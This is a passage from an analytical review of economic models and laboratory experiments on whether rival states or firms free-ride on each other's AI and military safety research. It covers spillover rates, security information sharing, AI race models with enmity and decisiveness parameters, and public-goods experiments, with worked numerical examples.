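When ω is negative, the assumption most likely to fail is that θ stays fixed, because each state then has a reason to classify its findings. If both states could stop all leaks, θ would fall to 0 and each would return to 1 unit of research and 1 unit of knowledge. At constant costs, secrecy between hostile states can therefore leave both better informed about safety, though each must pay for all its own research. The loss in the bottom row of the table occurs only if the findings help an enemy and the government cannot keep them secret. If ω were 0.5 and both states published everything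 (θ = 1), each side's knowledge would reach 1.5.

### When borrowing takes research of one's own

All of these models let a state use its rival's findings without any preparation. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to build absorptive capacity, the ability to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Spillovers then have two opposite effects. They let a firm do less research of its own, but they also make that research more rewarding, because it helps the firm use what others have found. Cohen and Levinthal showed that the second effect can be larger, so an industry may do more research when more knowledge leaks, contrary to the traditional result.

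The logarithmic model can illustrate this with ω set back to 0. Suppose that a state can use a share of its rival's research equal to θ times its own research, so that a state with half the programme can make use of half as much. A's knowledge is then

K_A = x_A + θ·x_A·x_B = x_A·(1 + θ·x_B)

A state that does 10 per cent more research now gets 10 per cent more knowledge, however much its rival does. Each state therefore does 1 unit, as it would alone, so there is no free-riding. Knowledge rises to 1 + θ, or 1.5 at θ = 0.5. The states still underinvest, because their joint payoff would be highest if each did about 1.41 units.

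Research can also rise above its original level. Suppose a state can't use its rival's findings until it has done 1.2 units of research itself, enough for a test range and a team that knows how to run it. After that, it can use half of them. Alone, the state would have stopped at 1 unit. Access to the rival's findings makes the extra 0.2 worthwhile, so each state does 1.2 units and ends up with 1.8 units of knowledge.

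Some company data support the idea. Cohen and Levinthal, in *Absorptive Capacity*, a 1990 follow-up, found that spillovers had a positive effect on research in two groups of industries, though they did not regard this as a direct test of their model. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, later used absorptive capacity to study how countries catch up with each other or fall behind, and how they might coordinate climate policy.

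In military AI, whether a state can free-ride depends largely on which kind of research builds the skill to use a rival's safety findings. A Chinese institute that wants to adapt an American fog test to its own sensors needs people who understand both, and this may lead it to expand its testing programme. But an institute that develops drone vision already employs engineers who could probably run the test. If ordinary weapons development supplies the skill, a state can use a rival's safety findings without doing safety research of its own. The need for absorptive capacity seems to limit free-riding more in areas where weapons development teaches little about the problem, which might include proving that an autonomous weapon will always accept a recall order.

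### Firms that share security information

In the late 1990s, the US government began encouraging companies to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where members of an industry share information about cyberattacks and defences. Economists' models of these centres are closer to the military problem than models of cost-cutting research are, because the firms share knowledge about how to prevent harm. Two of the best-known models reach opposite conclusions.

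*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) considers two firms that each spend money to reduce the chance of a security breach and also benefit from a share θ of the other's spending. If a dollar of protection gained from the other firm replaces a dollar of its own, a firm cuts its spending until it is exactly as secure as before. This is the published counterpart of the ω = 0 case.

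Security can also rise or fall when borrowed protection works differently from a firm's own. Gordon and colleagues gave an example of each:

- In the first, the chance of a breach is 1/[(x + 1)(y + 1)], where x is a firm's own spending and y is what it gets from its partner. If a breach costs 100, a firm on its own spends 9 and faces a 10 per cent chance. Two such firms sharing three quarters of their findings would spend only 4 each, and the chance would fall to 5 per cent.
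- In the second, the chance is e^(−x²−2x)/(y + 1). A firm facing the same loss of 100 cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once it receives 1 unit of help, and the chance of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent.

The two examples differ in what a firm loses by cutting its spending. In the first, the early dollars remove the largest fraction of the remaining risk, so a firm making deep cuts soon has a reason to stop cutting. In the second, later dollars remove a larger fraction than early ones, so a firm that has cut back gets less from the next dollar and settles for slightly worse security. Safety research might resemble the second example if a testing programme achieved little until it was nearly complete.

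Gordon and colleagues also concluded that if each firm could choose how much to share, neither would share anything. Suppose that each firm would spend 1 if nothing were shared, and that protection borrowed from the other firm replaces its own dollar for dollar. If firm 2 shares half its findings and firm 1 shares none, firm 2 spends 1 and firm 1 needs to spend only 0.5. If firm 1 also shares half, firm 2 cuts its spending to 0.67, and firm 1 has to raise its own to 0.67. Sharing encourages the partner to free-ride, which leaves the firm less to borrow. Even a state that had nothing to fear from its rival's weapons might therefore keep its findings secret so that the rival continues its own research.

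As a remedy, they proposed that the sharing organisation charge each firm for its partner's losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. This amounts to setting ω at 1 by contract. In the logarithmic model, it would bring two states with no stake of their own in each other's losses back to 1 unit of research each, their joint optimum. No organisation could bill Washington for a Chinese accident, but fear of a war that neither side wants provides part of the same incentive.

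Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found no such free-riding in their main model. Two firms selling competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share before they set their prices. When one firm invests or shares more, the other does more of both, so investment and sharing are strategic complements. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference mainly to demand. In their model, customers buy more from a firm when they think it is secure, and they have more confidence in it when they know its competitor is helping it. With more customers at higher prices, each firm gains more from the next improvement. Better security also softens price competition, so firms in more competitive industries share more in the model.

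The model by Gordon and colleagues assumes that security only prevents losses and brings in no customers, and that a partner's findings never make a firm's own spending more valuable. These assumptions separate it from Gal-Or and Ghose's model, in which neither firm shares unless the confidence effect is positive. The latter model also requires that a competitor's investment not draw away too many of a firm's customers.

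Gal-Or and Ghose also showed how free-riding can return. Some security costs, such as licence fees and extra servers, grow with sales. If shared findings lower those costs for a competitor, it can afford to cut its prices. This weakens the incentive to share, and one firm's sharing may lead the other to share less. They note that this brings their predictions closer to those of Gordon and colleagues and of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin.

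The disagreement may be partly about what "investment" means. Gordon and colleagues mean money spent. Gal-Or and Ghose say their investment variable can stand for the overall level of security a firm attains, which shared information lets it reach at a lower cost. On that reading, firms could attain more security while spending less, and the two models would partly be about different things, one about spending on research and the other about the level of safety that results.

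For rival militaries, the model by Gordon and colleagues seems a better starting point than the confidence effect. A military version of that effect is conceivable. A massacre by a malfunctioning Chinese drone swarm could turn Congress against American swarms too, so the Pentagon might value Chinese safety research for the sake of its own programme. But militaries don't share customers whose trust brings both business, and Beijing would not welcome American admirals becoming more willing to deploy drones. The model by Gordon and colleagues does need one large change. It assumes that a firm's losses don't depend on whether its partner suffers a breach (ω = 0), though they acknowledge that a firm that profits from its partner's breaches has a reason not to share. Rival militaries can profit from each other's failures or be drawn into war by them, so ω is unlikely to be zero.

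## AI race models in which one side's safety depends on the other's

Two firms that share security information usually expect both to stay in business. A state may see its rival differently if it believes the first military to field a new AI system will gain a lasting advantage. In models of such races, precautions slow a state down, so it can use safety knowledge from its rival either to become safer or to drop some of its own precautions and go faster.

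These models start with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first advanced AI and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The team with the highest performance always wins and the others stop work, so the chance of a disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

### A race between two states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised that model and applied it to two states developing a dangerous military technology. State A starts with a research capability, c_A, which depends on factors such as the size of its economy and its military budget. It then chooses its safety research, x_A, between 0 and 1. Safety research reduces its performance, which equals c_A − x_A. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability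 equal to the winner's x and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally.

A state's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If the rival wins and the technology works, the payoff is 1 − η, where η is enmity. A's expected payoff is therefore

x_A·P_A + (1 − η)·x_B·P_B

where P_A and P_B are the two states' chances of winning. At η = 0.1, losing to a careful rival is nearly as good as winning. At η = 1, it is as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity may be high: the states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may bring the winner a large increase in power. They expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because losing that race would cost little.

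The chance of winning depends on A's lead in performance and on the race's decisiveness, m:

P_A = 1 / (1 + e^(−m·lead))

With a lead of 0.2, A wins 73 per cent of the time at m = 5 and 88 per cent at m = 10. At m = 0 each state has an even chance of winning, and neither has any reason to skimp on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use early work on the atomic bomb as an example of low decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much an extra unit of effort would help. American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable. Those results concerned how to build a weapon, but researchers could also start concealing safety findings as a technology comes within reach. If they did, θ would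 fall just as the race became most dangerous.

How much safety research do the states do? Suppose that neither knows its own capability or its rival's, so each expects to win half the time. Another unit of safety research is worth ½ to a state, because it prevents a disaster only in the half of cases in which that state wins. It also costs the state some of its chance of winning. Let f be the rate at which performance raises that chance. If both states do x, winning is worth x and losing is worth (1 − η)x, so the cost is f times the difference, ηx. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

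x = 1/(2ηf)

or 1, if that is smaller. In several of their simulations, Emery-Xu and colleagues set η to 0.9 and let capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1.44. With those values, f is 0.69 in the most decisive race possible. Each state then does 0.8 units of safety research, and the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent. Both would be better off at x = 1, where each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster.

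Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states know each other's capabilities, less decisive races become safer and highly decisive ones more dangerous. With their values for η and capability, the effect reverses at m = 6. If each state knows only its own capability, weak states take the greatest risks, since they have little other hope of winning. In the most decisive race, a state with a capability of 0.5 does 0.26 units of safety research, the strongest possible state does 0.76, and the chance of a disaster rises to about 49 per cent. If each state also knows its rival's capability, the gap between them determines how much safety research each does. At a gap of 0.45, the leader does 0.5 units and the laggard only 0.05. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the leader does the full unit. The laggard could still overtake it by doing less than 0.1 units, but winning that way would be worth less than the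 0.1 it gets when the careful leader wins.

Sharing a safety finding may reveal how far a programme has got. If a state publishes a method for testing swarms of 500 drones, its rival may infer that it has such swarms or soon will. If the two states are close in capability, that knowledge could make them race harder, even though the method makes both safer.

### When the loser's precautions also count

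Both sides may run dangerous tests before either wins. In the race to launch a satellite, for example, an American test failed in December 1957 before the first American success early the next year. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore extended their model so that the loser's precautions count too. If A wins, the chance of avoiding a disaster is

γ·x_A + (1 − γ)·x_B

At γ = 1, only the winner's safety research matters. At γ = 0.5, the loser's matters just as much.

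A unit of A's safety research now has weight γ if A wins and 1 − γ if B wins. In the latter case it protects an outcome that is worth only 1 − η to A. On average, the unit is worth ½[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)] instead of ½. The cost in lost speed is the same as before, so in the case where neither state knows any capabilities, each does

x = [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)] / (2ηf)

This is the paper's Proposition 6. The term in square brackets simplifies to 1 − (1 − γ)η, so sharing responsibility multiplies each state's safety research by that factor, provided x is below its maximum of 1. With γ = 0.5 and bitter rivals (η = 0.9), the factor is 0.55. In the example, each state's safety research falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the chance of a disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

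For friendlier states with η = 0.1, the factor is 0.95. Even this small cut would usually not occur, because such states would already be at the maximum unless their capabilities had to fall within a range narrower than 0.2. The danger arises when high enmity is combined with shared responsibility.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, because part of the benefit of a state's precautions goes to the other state. They cite the example of air pollution, where states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. The economist Todd Sandler attributed the difference to states keeping a larger share of the benefit when they cut sulphur.

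A weak state, by contrast, does more safety research if the loser's precautions count, provided that each state knows its own capability and η is below 1. It will probably lose, but it gains something if its precautions help the winner avoid a disaster. If enmity and γ are both low enough, the weakest states even do the maximum amount of safety research. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this extra caution adds to the danger, because moderately strong states now take the greatest risks, and they are more likely to win than weak ones. They do not measure how much of the added risk comes from this selection effect and how much from the public-good effect. When states know each other's capabilities, the equations are too complex for a general solution, but simulations at m = 5 and m = 10 also show risk rising steadily as γ falls.

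### Shared responsibility and shared knowledge

γ describes shared responsibility for risk, not knowledge that spills over. If the Chinese navy tests its drones more carefully, the strait becomes safer for American ships, but American engineers learn nothing from that alone. The model has no spillover rate.

A knowledge spillover is easy to add because the two formulas have nearly the same form. Suppose that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and that it avoids one with probability K, the winner's safety knowledge, up to a maximum of 1. If A wins, K is x_A + θ·x_B. The formula for shared responsibility is this sum multiplied by γ, with θ = (1 − γ)/γ. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes nobody's choice, so γ = 0.5 and θ = 1 lead to the same amount of safety research, but the resulting safety is quite different. The table uses the earlier example, the most decisive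 race with η = 0.9. The two columns that involve knowledge are an illustration and do not come from a published study.

| Spillover rate θ | Equivalent γ | Safety research by each state | Safety knowledge of each state | Chance of disaster with shared knowledge | Chance of disaster with shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 16% | 44% |
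| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 12% | 56% |

Safety research falls by nearly half under both shared responsibility and shared knowledge, but a disaster becomes almost three times as likely under shared responsibility and less likely under shared knowledge. Proposition 6 is therefore not evidence that spillovers of safety knowledge make races more dangerous.

The states offset most of the gain from spillovers by doing less research themselves. If both had stayed at 0.8 units of research when θ rose to 0.5, they would have had more than enough knowledge to rule out a disaster. Instead, their knowledge rises only from 0.80 to 0.84. In general, spillovers multiply knowledge by 1 + (1 − η)θ. The logarithmic model gives the same multiplier if the stake ω is 1 − η. At η = 1, spillovers add nothing to the states' knowledge. The model also assumes that a state never prefers a disaster to a safe victory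 by its rival, so it leaves out the negative stakes that can make spillovers harmful.

Economists call this risk compensation, in which people who are better protected take more risks. When borrowed findings make A's system safer, winning is worth more to A because it is less likely to end in disaster. A then has more reason to move fast, so it gives up some of its own safety research to do so. B does the same, so neither gets ahead. How much safety remains depends on what a state must give up for it. In an August 2023 manuscript of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Trager and colleagues (2021) of the trade-off between safety and performance. In that model, states choose more safety when the trade-off is more concave, meaning roughly that the first safety improvements slow a state down only a little and later ones slow it down more. Findings that allow the first precautions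 with almost no loss of speed may therefore do more good than findings that slightly reduce the loss from every precaution.

The fall in research in the table is also not free-riding in the strict sense, since neither state cuts back because it expects the other to do more. For evenly matched states, the two efforts are strategic complements whenever θ is below 1, meaning that extra safety research by B leads A to do more. B's extra caution slows it down, so A is more likely to win and has more reason to make its own system safe. At θ = 1, B's extra research makes no difference to A's. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that a democracy does less safety research when it races an autocracy that cuts corners than when it races another democracy.

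However, this depends on each unit of safety knowledge reducing risk by the same amount. If returns diminish strongly, as in the logarithmic model, findings borrowed from B would make A's next unit of research less useful, and free-riding could return. It is hard to say which effect would be larger without knowing how fast returns diminish, and none of these models estimates that.

### Waiting for the rival to go first

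A state can also free-ride on its rival's experience. If China deploys an autonomous swarm and it works, or attacks the wrong ships, the Pentagon learns something about its own swarms without risking them.

Economists study such situations as strategic experimentation. In *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), Bolton and Harris modeled several players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality. Everyone sees every trial's result, but only the player who runs the trial bears its cost, so each player experiments too little. Good news from one player's trial may encourage others to experiment later, which gives the first player a reason to run it and partly offsets the problem. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) studied a simpler version, in which a single success proves that the risky option is good, and found that players still give up on it too early.

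In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) combined this incentive to wait with a race. Two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can either deploy its system or beta test it. Beta testing catches some but not all unsafe systems. Deployment reveals for certain whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps more than half the market if the other enters later. The two systems may share flaws, for example because the firms built them on similar foundation models.

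Premature deployment is easiest to see when beta testing is perfect, since nobody then needs to deploy a system to learn about it. Suppose that an unsafe system costs a firm as much as a safe one earns, that both periods count equally, and that each system has a chance λ of being unsafe. If λ is above ½, deploying untested systems loses money on average, and the firms would earn most together by waiting. A firm deploys anyway, whatever its competitor does, if

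(chance that both systems are safe) × (k − ½) > 2λ − 1

where k is the first mover's later market share. The left side is the gain from being first. It depends on both systems being safe because otherwise there is no later competitor to beat. The right side is the expected loss from deploying an untested system.

If λ is 0.55 and k is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.1. When the two systems have entirely separate flaws, the chance that both are safe is about 20 per cent and the gain is 0.08. This is less than the expected loss, so neither firm will deploy alone. But if both deploy, they split the market and each bears only half the loss, so each will deploy if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. When the systems have exactly the same flaws, the chance that both are safe rises to 45 per cent and the gain to 0.18,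 so each firm deploys too early, whatever it expects the other to do.

The opposite problem can arise when beta testing misses many flaws and the systems share them. One firm's deployment then tells the other all it needs to know. Let λ be 0.6 and k be 0.6, and suppose that testing catches three quarters of unsafe systems. The formulas in the paper give these profits:

| | Competitor deploys now | Competitor waits |
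|---|---|---|
| Firm deploys now | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Firm waits | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait. Together they earn 0.14, although they would have earned 0.20 if both had deployed. If λ were 0.57, one firm would deploy and the other would watch. The pair would lose nothing by this, because systems with identical flaws need only one trial.

Shared flaws therefore raise the reward for being first, which favours premature deployment, but also make the competitor's experience more informative, which favours waiting. In the general case, Choi and colleagues find that a larger first-mover advantage moves firms from waiting too long to deploying too early. A higher chance of failure has the opposite effect, and when that chance is high enough, neither firm deploys first and there is no distortion. A firm also stops learning from its competitor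 once its own tests are good enough, because it would then trust a clean result even after the competitor's system failed.

The model is about firms, and it assumes that everyone sees whether a deployed system was safe. Militaries hide their failures when they can, so a rival state would learn less from them. Two armies that trained their drones on the same public images, or adapted the same open model, might share enough flaws to learn something from each other's mistakes. But a state that believed a drone swarm would decide a war over Taiwan would probably not wait to see how its rival's swarm performed.

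It is also unclear whether this kind of waiting makes anyone less safe. The firms in the example wait longer than would maximize their joint profit, but the public may benefit from the delay. Choi and colleagues show that when a failure would do great harm to society, it is often best for neither firm to deploy in the first period. A military that holds back its drones to watch its rival free-rides on the rival's experience, but it also keeps untested weapons off the battlefield.

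### When the most reckless side sets the risk

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), all players develop and use the technology, and a mistake by any of them is a catastrophe for everyone. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own system. Looser controls make the system stronger, but beyond some unknown point they trigger the catastrophe. The overall risk depends only on the player with the loosest controls.

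A player that is more careful than its rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it always gains by loosening its controls to match. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of control, which is set by the player that values winning most. Safety here is a weakest-link good, like accident prevention by two navies in the same strait. Hirshleifer found that people provide such goods relatively well, but Polborn shows that competition removes much of this advantage. In one example, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. Two players accept a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe if strength has a moderate effect on who wins, and a 42 per cent chance if it has a very strong effect. With three players the figures are slightly lower, at 6.1 and 39 per cent, because one player's extra strength is less likely to decide the contest.

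A player who shows restraint in this model gives up only strength. The model includes no safety research, so a player can't avoid paying for it by borrowing a rival's findings. But the model does suggest that, in such a race, shared findings would have to reach the reckless side to reduce the danger. If the United States makes its own weapons safer and China learns nothing, Chinese weapons are just as likely to start the catastrophe as before. The careful state therefore has a strong reason to share what it knows, as the United States did with permissive action links.

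The reckless side's response depends on the kind of finding. In the example, risk rises in proportion to how loose the controls are. Suppose a shared finding halves the risk at every setting. Both players then make their controls twice as loose, and the chance of catastrophe remains 6.7 per cent. This follows from Polborn's observation that the equilibrium risk does not depend on how steeply risk rises. The players use the entire improvement to gain strength. But if they have already removed all controls, they cannot loosen them further, and the finding halves the chance of catastrophe. The same finding could therefore reduce risk in a desperate race but not in a moderately competitive one.

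Other findings might make some settings completely safe without changing how fast risk rises beyond them. A proof that a drone will always accept a recall order within a certain range might be an example. Polborn's general model allows for such a safe zone, though his numerical example does not have one. If a shared finding removed the first 5 percentage points of risk from every setting that carried at least that much, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 6.7 to 2 per cent, because the players would loosen their controls only slightly in response. If strength had a very strong effect on who won, the chance would fall only from 42 to 39 per cent. These figures extend the published example and are only illustrative, but they suggest that racing would offset less of the benefit from proofs of safety than from findings that make every risk a little smaller.

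### What other recent models let competitors share

Safety knowledge plays a smaller role in other recent race models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* fixes each lab's safety effort and lets the labs choose how fast to advance. In its illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The labs race partly because each wants to arrive first and partly because each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates.

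Spillovers of capability findings, rather than safety findings, can remove both motives in that model. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each lab bears the full danger of its own speed. The labs then slow down to the pace that the common rule would have set. The paper notes that real releases fall short of this, since they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The prospects are worse for militaries, because they would have to publish exactly the findings that defence ministries most want to keep secret. Still, the result is a useful counterpart to risk compensation, in which a state that borrows only safety findings can use them to get ahead. A state cannot get ahead this way if its rival can copy every advance.

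The same paper summarises two other models from 2026. In one, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that decide how fast to approach a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. In the other, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more developers, more of it goes towards speed. As summarised there, neither result concerns safety findings that pass from one developer to another.

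*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closest to including a spillover rate, although it models a market, not a race. A supplier trains an AI model and sells access to several competing firms. The supplier's safety training benefits every firm, but less than the firm's own would, because it is less relevant to the firm's particular tasks. Each firm then adds its own safety training until more would not be worth the cost.

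Suppose a firm wants the equivalent of 100 units of safety training. If the supplier's work is worth 20 units to it, the firm does 80 of its own. If the supplier's work is worth 150, the firm does none and ends up with 150. Tsoy proves that the total never falls when the supplier does more, which matches the earlier public-goods result for research with a constant unit cost. The supplier may do too little because its negotiated fees cover only part of the benefit. Competition between the firms leads them to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

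In this model, competing firms pass nothing to each other, and the errors it covers are everyday ones, such as bad advice from a chatbot, not catastrophes. It could still describe one way rival militaries come to share safety knowledge. If American and Chinese drone makers both adapted the same openly released AI model, both would benefit from its developer's safety training, and each could cut its own safety work without relying on its rival to keep publishing. Both would depend instead on the developer, which would have no particular reason to test how its model behaved in a weapon.

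## Laboratory experiments on contributions, spillovers and races

The models so far assume that each side works out its best choice and ignores benefits to the other unless it has a stake in them. Economists test such assumptions by paying people to play games with similar incentives.

### How much people give

Most of these experiments use a version of the public-goods game. Suppose four players each receive 25 tokens. A player earns 5 cents for each token she keeps. If she contributes it, all four players, including her, get 2 cents each. Each contributed token therefore brings the group 8 cents but costs her 3, so a selfish player should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. Each player earns $1.25 if everyone keeps everything and $2.00 if everyone contributes everything. If three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything, the fourth earns $2.75 and the others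 earn $1.50 each.

John Ledyard's 1995 survey of these experiments, as summarised in *Children's Altruism*, found that players typically gave between a third and two thirds of their tokens. They gave more when a larger part of each contribution came back to them, and less as the game was repeated, though the amount did not drop to zero.

One explanation for the decline is conditional cooperation, in which people give more when others give more. If they give slightly less than they saw others give, contributions shrink even though nobody set out to free-ride. If two players each give 10 tokens in the first round, and then 80 per cent of what the other gave in the previous round, each will give about 3.3 tokens in the sixth. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, quote a participant in an earlier experiment who complained that everyone had put practically nothing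 into the group account, "including myself". Giving has also recovered when experimenters restarted a game, which would be odd if players had simply learned that free-riding pays.

Conditional cooperation can make players' efforts complements even when the payoffs do not. If two militaries each tested about as carefully as they thought the other did, they could gradually reduce their testing together, and an outsider might mistake this for free-riding.

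### Does it matter who gets the benefit?

In the standard game, a contribution is worth as much to each other player as to the giver, which corresponds to θ = 1. Goeree and colleagues varied these two returns separately, so their contribution experiment is the closest to one with a spillover rate. They asked 32 undergraduates to divide 25 tokens between keeping and contributing in ten situations, without telling them what the others had chosen. A die then decided which decision counted for money. A kept token was always worth 5 cents, and a contributed token returned either 2 or 4 cents to the giver, so a selfish player would have contributed nothing in any situation.

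The table shows the four situations with two players and a return of 4 cents to the giver.

| Return to the other player | Equivalent θ | Average contribution, out of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 4 cents | 1 | 12.4 |
| 6 cents | 1.5 | 11.7 |
| 12 cents | 3 | 14.5 |

Contributions nearly doubled between θ = 0.5 and θ = 1, although the giver's own return did not change. People evidently cared about benefits to others and were not giving only for the pleasure of giving, since that pleasure would not depend on how much the other person received. They also gave more when one person got the whole benefit than when three people shared it. When each token returned 2 cents to the giver, they contributed 7.7 tokens if each token also brought one other player 6 cents, but only 4.9 if it brought three others 2 cents each.

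The cost to the giver had the strongest effect. In groups of four where each contributed token earned the other members 2 cents each, raising the giver's own return from 2 to 4 cents per token increased the average contribution from 4.9 to 10.7 tokens. Goeree and colleagues attribute some of the giving to error, because a token contributed by mistake costs the giver only 1 cent when the return is 4 cents, compared with 3 cents when it is 2.

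After allowing for such errors, they estimated that the average player would give up 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. Individual estimates ranged from about −50 to 50 cents, and three of the 32 players never gave anything. In the logarithmic model, the average level of concern is equivalent to a stake of ω = 0.1, which at θ = 1 would raise each state's research only from 0.50 to 0.55 units. The prediction that people ignore benefits to others is therefore wrong, but correcting it changes little in that model. Rival militaries may also care less about each other than undergraduates do, which would make the change even smaller.

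### When contributions are compulsory

In the standard game, a contribution is worth the same to the giver however much the others give. But borrowed findings can make a state's next finding less useful, and this is a major reason for free-riding on research that the game leaves out. Andreoni used a game with diminishing returns, in which a selfish player gives about one token less for every two more tokens her partners give.

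He put 108 economics students into groups of three and gave each player seven tokens per round. In equilibrium, each player gives three tokens and earns 61 cents. If all three gave six, each would earn $1.09. Some players faced a tax of two tokens, which went to the public good. If the neutrality result is right, they should have cut their voluntary contributions from three tokens to one, leaving the total unchanged.

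The two-token tax raised total contributions by only 0.57 tokens per player, because voluntary contributions fell by 1.43 tokens, or 71.5 per cent of the tax. That share rose to 84 per cent in the last of the four rounds that each group played together. The average contribution of untaxed players reached the predicted three tokens in only three of 20 rounds, so they usually gave less than selfish players were predicted to give. The experiment showed little of the large gap between theory and behaviour found in the standard game.

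True displacement may be higher, because a taxed player who wanted to give less than two tokens could not. Chan, Godby and colleagues (1998), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, ran a similar game with 60 players and compared three tax levels, one of them zero. After correcting for this limit, they could rule out complete displacement in only one of three comparisons, the one most like Andreoni's. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's design and found almost complete displacement. If ministries respond to a levy as students do, these results suggest that a joint safety institute funded by a levy on both states would raise total safety spending by between very little and three tenths of what the institute spent.

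### Firms whose research leaks to a competitor

In Suetens (2008), *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, students ran competing firms in fixed pairs. Each firm chose every five rounds how much research to do to lower its unit cost, and set a price every round. Depending on the pair, either none or all of a firm's research leaked to its competitor. The table covers only the pairs that could not sign research contracts. The last column adds what each firm got from its competitor.

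| Spillover rate θ | Research predicted | Research observed | Cost cut per firm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 21.2 |

The leaks reduced research by 47 per cent, but each firm's costs fell by at least as much as without leaks, because it also benefited from its competitor's research. The slight improvement from 19.9 to 21.2 means little, since there were only 15 pairs in one group and 11 in the other.

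Spillovers caused only part of the fall, because Suetens also doubled the cost of research under full spillover (θ = 1) to preserve diminishing returns. Without that change, her formula would have predicted about twice as much research at θ = 1.

Players did 14 per cent more research than predicted when there were no spillovers and more than twice as much as predicted when there were, which brought them close to the 10.0 units that would have maximised their joint profit. Playing 35 rounds with the same partner may have helped. When Suetens let other pairs sign binding contracts, average research rose to 17.4 with full spillovers but hardly changed without them. In theory, contracts should raise research when θ is above a threshold near 1/2 and lower it when θ is below that, but only the increase appeared in the experiment.

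*Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets* (Suetens) found that research moved towards the cooperative level when spillovers were complete and the players could communicate. Otherwise, it moved towards the Nash equilibrium.

An older experiment, Isaac and Reynolds's *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model* (1988), is harder to interpret. Players invested in inventions whose arrival was uncertain. The Nash equilibrium predicted typical behaviour well, and larger groups did more research in total. The abstract describes research spending as "inversely related" to appropriability, the share of the benefit that an inventor keeps. Read literally, this means that players invested more when they kept less of the benefit, the opposite of the usual prediction and of what Suetens found. The study is therefore poor evidence that spillovers reduce research.

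### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) let players gain speed by being careless, an option none of the players above had. The 338 participants they analysed were recruited online and played in pairs as rival companies.

In each round, a player chose Safe and advanced one step, or chose Unsafe and advanced one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against an opponent who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The chance of a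 setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The paper's formulas give these expected earnings for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
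|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent, a player does better by matching an opponent who always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe. Choosing Safe therefore depends on trusting the opponent to do the same. Even at 90 per cent, players chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

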